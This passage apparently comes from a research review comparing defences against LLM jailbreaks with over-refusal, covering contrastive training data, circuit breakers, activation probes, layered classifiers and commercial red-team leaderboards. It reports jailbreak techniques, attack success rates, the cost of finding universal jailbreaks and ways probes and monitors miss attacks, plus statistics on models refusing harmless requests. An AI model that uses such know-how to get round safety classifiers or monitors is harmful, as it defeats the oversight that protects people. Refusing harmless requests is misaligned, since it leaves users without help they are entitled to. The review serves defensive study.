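| Llama 3.1 8B, LIS (2,400 examples) | 12.54% | 3.24% | 34.80% | 27.73% | 2.3 |
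| Llama 3.1 8B, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 7.25% | 1.16% | 59.20% | 49.16% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildJailbreak (262,000) | 23.34% | 14.86% | 6.40% | 28.52% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, LIS | 26.20% | 8.00% | 18.80% | 15.87% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, TRIDENT-Edge | 8.84% | 2.26% | 41.20% | 40.35% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, WildJailbreak | 24.81% | 12.26% | 6.00% | 28.46% | 1.8 |

LIS has the best overall score in the paper, a harmonic mean of safety and willingness to answer. But TRIDENT-Edge, the dataset that supplied LIS's harmful prompts, gives better protection against jailbreaks on both models. LIS scores higher overall mainly because it refuses less, and it is only slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. LIS has a clearer advantage over WildJailbreak on Llama, with fewer successful jailbreaks and about the same average over-refusal.

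The best evidence for training on both harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes comes from a comparison of three datasets of 2,400 examples each. A model trained only on harmful prompts handled 97.91% of harmful requests safely but answered only 43.52% of harmless ones. Training only on harmless lookalikes gave rates of 72.60% and 81.89%, and training on half of each gave 95.62% and 72.27%. The implied separations between harmful and harmless requests are 1.9, 1.5 and 2.3, so the model trained on the mixture told them apart better than either of the others.

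These were still fixed sets of jailbreaks, and TRIDENT-Edge deliberately includes jailbreak tactics, so success on them doesn't show that the model would resist a new kind of attack. The harmless prompts have a similar limit, because Li and colleagues based their method for writing them on the one used to create FalseReject, one of their five over-refusal tests.

### Whether better discrimination brings better robustness

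Li and colleagues argue that jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that look harmless, test the same skill as boundary-safe prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful. A model that judges the actual request instead of its appearance should handle both correctly.

This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the model uses the same judgement in both cases. To learn that "kill a Python process" is harmless, the model must discount an alarming word, whereas to catch a jailbreak it must recognise harm in a request that has few alarming words or surrounds them with a story. A model could learn the first skill from XSTest-style prompts without improving at the second, as the political pairs suggest.

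Training on harmless lookalikes can even make attacks slightly easier. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse mid-answer, then attacked it by prefilling. When they replaced the ordinary instructions in the harmless training data with harmless requests made from the triggers, the attack's success rate rose from 18.22% to 25.11% on SORRY-Bench and from 3.33% to 5.76% on HEx-PHI. Refusals of harmless JailbreakBench prompts fell from 92% to 39%, so the trade-off was probably worthwhile. X-Boundary's separation loss likewise reduced over-refusal on most models without stopping more attacks.

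Training is more likely to reduce both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests when it includes disguised examples of harmful and harmless requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that triggers refusal when it detects a jailbreak. It initially flagged 78% of harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, but none after the researchers added hard negatives to its training. The defence still reduced attack success on HarmBench requests from 93.5% to 5.5%, and the success rate of an optimised suffix from 97.5% to 6.5%. The suffix search used no gradients, so a stronger attack might do better.

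Judging answers instead of requests may also help reduce both jailbreaks and over-refusal, because a suspicious word in the request then matters less. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) compared over-refusal on four models. With circuit breakers, the models refused between 16.5% and 27.0% of harmless prompts, compared with between 20.0% and 51.0% after ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers led to fewer of these refusals on every model, and in other tests they also made models much harder to attack with suffixes. *TERM* (2026), which needs no training, blocked the most jailbreaks and refused the fewest harmless prompts of eight defences tested on three models.

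Reasoning is another way to improve both safety and helpfulness. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to consider harmful readings of a request before giving a safe answer. They rewarded the reasoning for exploring harm, up to a limit, and the final answer for safety. They also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, which discouraged the model from refusing everything.

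They combined the share of GCG and PAIR attacks the model resisted with the share of boundary-safe prompts it answered. The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 when they rewarded only the final result. However, they used a quadratic mean, which favours uneven results. A model that refused everything would score √[(1² + 0²)/2], or 0.71, about the same as one that scored 71% on both measures. With the harmonic mean that Li and colleagues used, the model that refused everything would score zero.

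Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text. The safety of its final answers on ClearHarm requests then averaged 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model with the simpler reward. The gain is small, but the combined score was also better, as one would expect if the model had learned to examine a request more carefully before deciding.

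## Whether results from small open models carry over to deployed systems

Researchers have tested most contrastive defences on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Most people use larger models through services that add their own safeguards. The test results apply to these services only if they hold for larger models and for models combined with other safeguards.

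Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. Guided reasoning reduced attack success about as much on the 70B version of Llama as on the 8B version. Irpan and colleagues got strong results from DPO and output consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. Larger models can also share the weaknesses of small ones. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

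The step from a model to a whole system is harder, because a service has several chances to stop an attack.

### What surrounds the model

In a typical deployed system, an input classifier checks the request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer. Probes can look for signs of harm in the model's activations, and another monitor can read its chain of thought. The company can also watch for accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and suspend them. For a system with only the two classifiers and the model's own refusals:

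P(attack succeeds) = P(request passes) × P(model complies) × P(answer passes)

Each probability applies only to attacks that got through the previous step. If 20% of the disguised requests pass the input classifier, the model complies with half of those, and 20% of the resulting answers pass the output classifier, then 2% of the attacks succeed. A service without classifiers would have the same success rate if its model complied with 2% of the requests. An outsider who sees only that rate can't tell whether the model has a good refusal boundary or a poor one backed by good classifiers.

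Users of a hosted model can't run embedding attacks or gradient searches on the model itself, and they can prefill its answers only if the service allows it. The high success rates of embedding attacks against circuit breakers and the triplet defence are therefore mostly a problem for open models. But users of hosted models can still send role-play prompts, translate their requests and change their approach after a refusal.

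### How FAR.AI tested four commercial systems

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of deployed safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their developers' APIs. The conditions were nearly identical, though settings such as the maximum answer length differed.

The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, including role-play, encodings and invented examples of earlier compliance. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer on harmful requests in five domains, dropping weak combinations early to save money. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

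No universal jailbreaks were found for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. Compared with human labels, the automated judges used to score the attacks missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones, so the true numbers are probably higher.

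Dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, therefore reports that each broke for under $300. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one reliable jailbreak for a given domain:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

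The attacker first tests each combination on 8 requests, then tests only the promising ones on 95 more, for a total of 103. If one combination in ten passes the first test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per combination. At 5 cents an attempt and with one reliable jailbreak in every 50 combinations, the attacker would spend about $44 to find one. The full estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly identical to each other.

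The next table shows these estimates, along with the share of plain harmful requests that each service blocked before the model began to answer. The shares are averages over two equally large sets of requests:

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 1% | Over $14,200 | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
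| Biological | 90% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | Over $14,200 | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | Over $14,200 | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | Over $14,200 | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Fable 5 blocked every plain request in every domain, and its cost was also over $14,200 throughout.

Biology is the only domain in which the random search broke none of the four systems, and also the only one in which all four blocked most plain requests before the model answered. This suggests that the outer layers accounted for much of the resistance there. They can't fully explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which blocked almost no plain chemical requests in advance but still withstood every chemical jailbreak. Its trained refusals may have stopped those attacks, or a monitor may have caught them later. The result for Fable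 5 is even less informative about its refusal boundary, because the system blocked the plain requests before its model could answer. The researchers measured early blocking only on plain requests, so the rates may differ for disguised ones.

Timm and colleagues also asked each model whether the plain requests were harmful. Grok 4.5 either labelled the request harmful or blocked it in 359 of 360 cases, and the other systems did so in all 360. Grok and Gemini could therefore recognise these harms when they were stated openly. They failed because the jailbreaks either hid the harm or kept the model from acting on what it recognised, much as in the experiments on small models.

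These tests don't rule out universal jailbreaks. Although none turned up among 1,000 random combinations, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or some 300,000, could still be universal. The tests also left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks because developers tend to patch the exact wording, but the underlying techniques were mostly well known. The leading developers may have trained their models or classifiers on similar attacks, so these results don't show how their systems would handle a new technique.

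Fable 5 had been jailbroken a few weeks before FAR.AI's test. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic addressed the jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later.

### Later tests and persistent attackers

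Rankings like FAR.AI's can change quickly. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026) also placed Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, but a later model, Grok 4.7 High, is third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

The newest commercial models still give way occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, has these results from November 2026:

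| Model | Chemical jailbreaks that succeeded, per attempt | Biological jailbreaks that succeeded, per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, 20 attempts at a chemical jailbreak would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Repeated attempts tend to help less than that because a model refuses some requests almost every time. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, five times each. The models worked as agents that could use software tools but not the internet. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). If its runs had been independent, it would have complied at least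 once on 95% of the requests, but it did so on 68.3%.

Arena's results also suggest that the start of a response still matters in current models. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. This is consistent with shallow alignment, but the requests that led straight to tool use may have looked less dangerous.

A patient person can do better than a prepared list of attacks. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office in spring 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first to help with violence or attacks on infrastructure, but in under 12 hours per service, investigators got information from each that the office judged usable for planning an attack. These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's results, since the office tested earlier in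 the year, covered other harms and could adjust to each refusal. Cisco's *proprietary problems* likewise found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked 15 closed models differently.

### Training the model to judge its answer

Safe-completion training, the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, gives better evidence about the effect of training itself. Yuan and colleagues give an example of how the older, intent-based training could fail. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a slightly blunter one asking for the same information.

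Safe-completion training teaches a model to answer fully, give general information without usable details, or refuse and suggest something safer. During reinforcement learning, the model loses more reward for a serious violation than for a borderline one. Like circuit breakers, this approach depends on the model detecting harm in its own answer, so it may share their weakness in multi-turn conversations.

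To isolate the effect of safe completion, the researchers trained two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned safe completion. The researchers tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model's answers were safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The production models o3 and GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, but they differ in many ways besides their safety training.

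This main comparison did not test jailbreaks. Some users may have tried to disguise what they wanted, but nobody optimised the prompts to defeat either model. The results are good evidence that judging the answer helps with ambiguous requests, which many role-play and multi-turn attacks use. Measuring how much it helps against a determined attacker would require a separate test, and the same pair of models would be ideal for it.

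### Probes for Gemini

Defences outside the model's own refusals also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little to the cost of the service because the model computes those activations anyway, whereas checking every request with another language model could double it.

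Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The simplest kind scores every token and takes the average, which dilutes a small harmful passage. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any average above zero:

| Prompt length | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.99 | 5 |

The probe detects the harmful passage in the short prompt but misses it in the long one. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe, MultiMax, that learns several ways of scoring tokens and adds up the highest score from each. It did better on long prompts without being trained on any, which avoids training that costs more than ten times as much as training on short prompts.

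Besides a better design, the probes needed varied training data to handle unfamiliar inputs, and they still had some trouble with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. The training data excluded existing jailbreaks and automated attacks, so this tested the probes on unseen attacks. The researchers also report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Probes therefore seem to depend on their training data much as refusals do, which limits how far either can compensate for the other.

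Combining different detectors helped. In one system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margin was uncertain.

Google used these findings in the cyber-misuse probes it deployed in Gemini. Six months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests before answering, and universal jailbreaks got past its cyber safeguards. The probes may not have covered the API that FAR.AI used, or may have worked in a way that the test didn't record, and outsiders can't tell which.

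### Separating the refusal boundary from the other layers

CL Security Labs, a small security company, tested what the outer layers add by attacking the same 405-billion-parameter open model with and without them. Its attacks never succeeded through a hosting company's shared service, which filtered requests, but succeeded 26.6% of the time through a dedicated connection to the model. CL Security Labs' checking process is proprietary, so the exact numbers deserve caution. Still, testing only the shared service would have led to a large overestimate of the model's own resistance.

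Comparisons between open and closed models have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their developers' services and open models without safety classifiers. These conditions are realistic for an attacker, but a closed model's lead could come entirely from its classifiers.

Anthropic could make a similar comparison with its own models. According to AI Safety Newsletter, Claude Mythos is the version of Fable 5 without safeguards, available only to trusted organisations. Running the same attacks on both would show what the safeguards contribute, if both versions have the same refusal training.

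*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish safety evaluations from both before and after they add mitigations. If the first test uses a model without refusal training and the second uses the finished service, a third is necessary, on the trained model without outer layers. To learn what contrastive training adds, a company would also have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without, and test each with the outer layers on and off. The attack success rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

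| Safety training | Outer layers off | Outer layers on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 50% | 4% |
| Contrastive | 10% | 3% |

Here contrastive training stops four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against the model alone, but only a quarter of those that would otherwise succeed against the whole system, because the classifiers already catch most of the attacks that the training would stop. If the layers failed independently, the bottom-right figure would be 0.8%. Experiments on small models estimate only the left column, so even if their results carried over perfectly to a large model, the training might make little difference to the service.

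Records of which layer stopped each attack would help explain such a result. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) proposes sorting failures by whether the safeguard acts on the input or the output, and whether it looks for literal wording or intent. The company should also measure over-refusal in all four versions and let an attacker adapt to each one separately. An attacker who practised only against the full system might mainly learn to get past the classifiers, leaving the model's own refusals largely untested.
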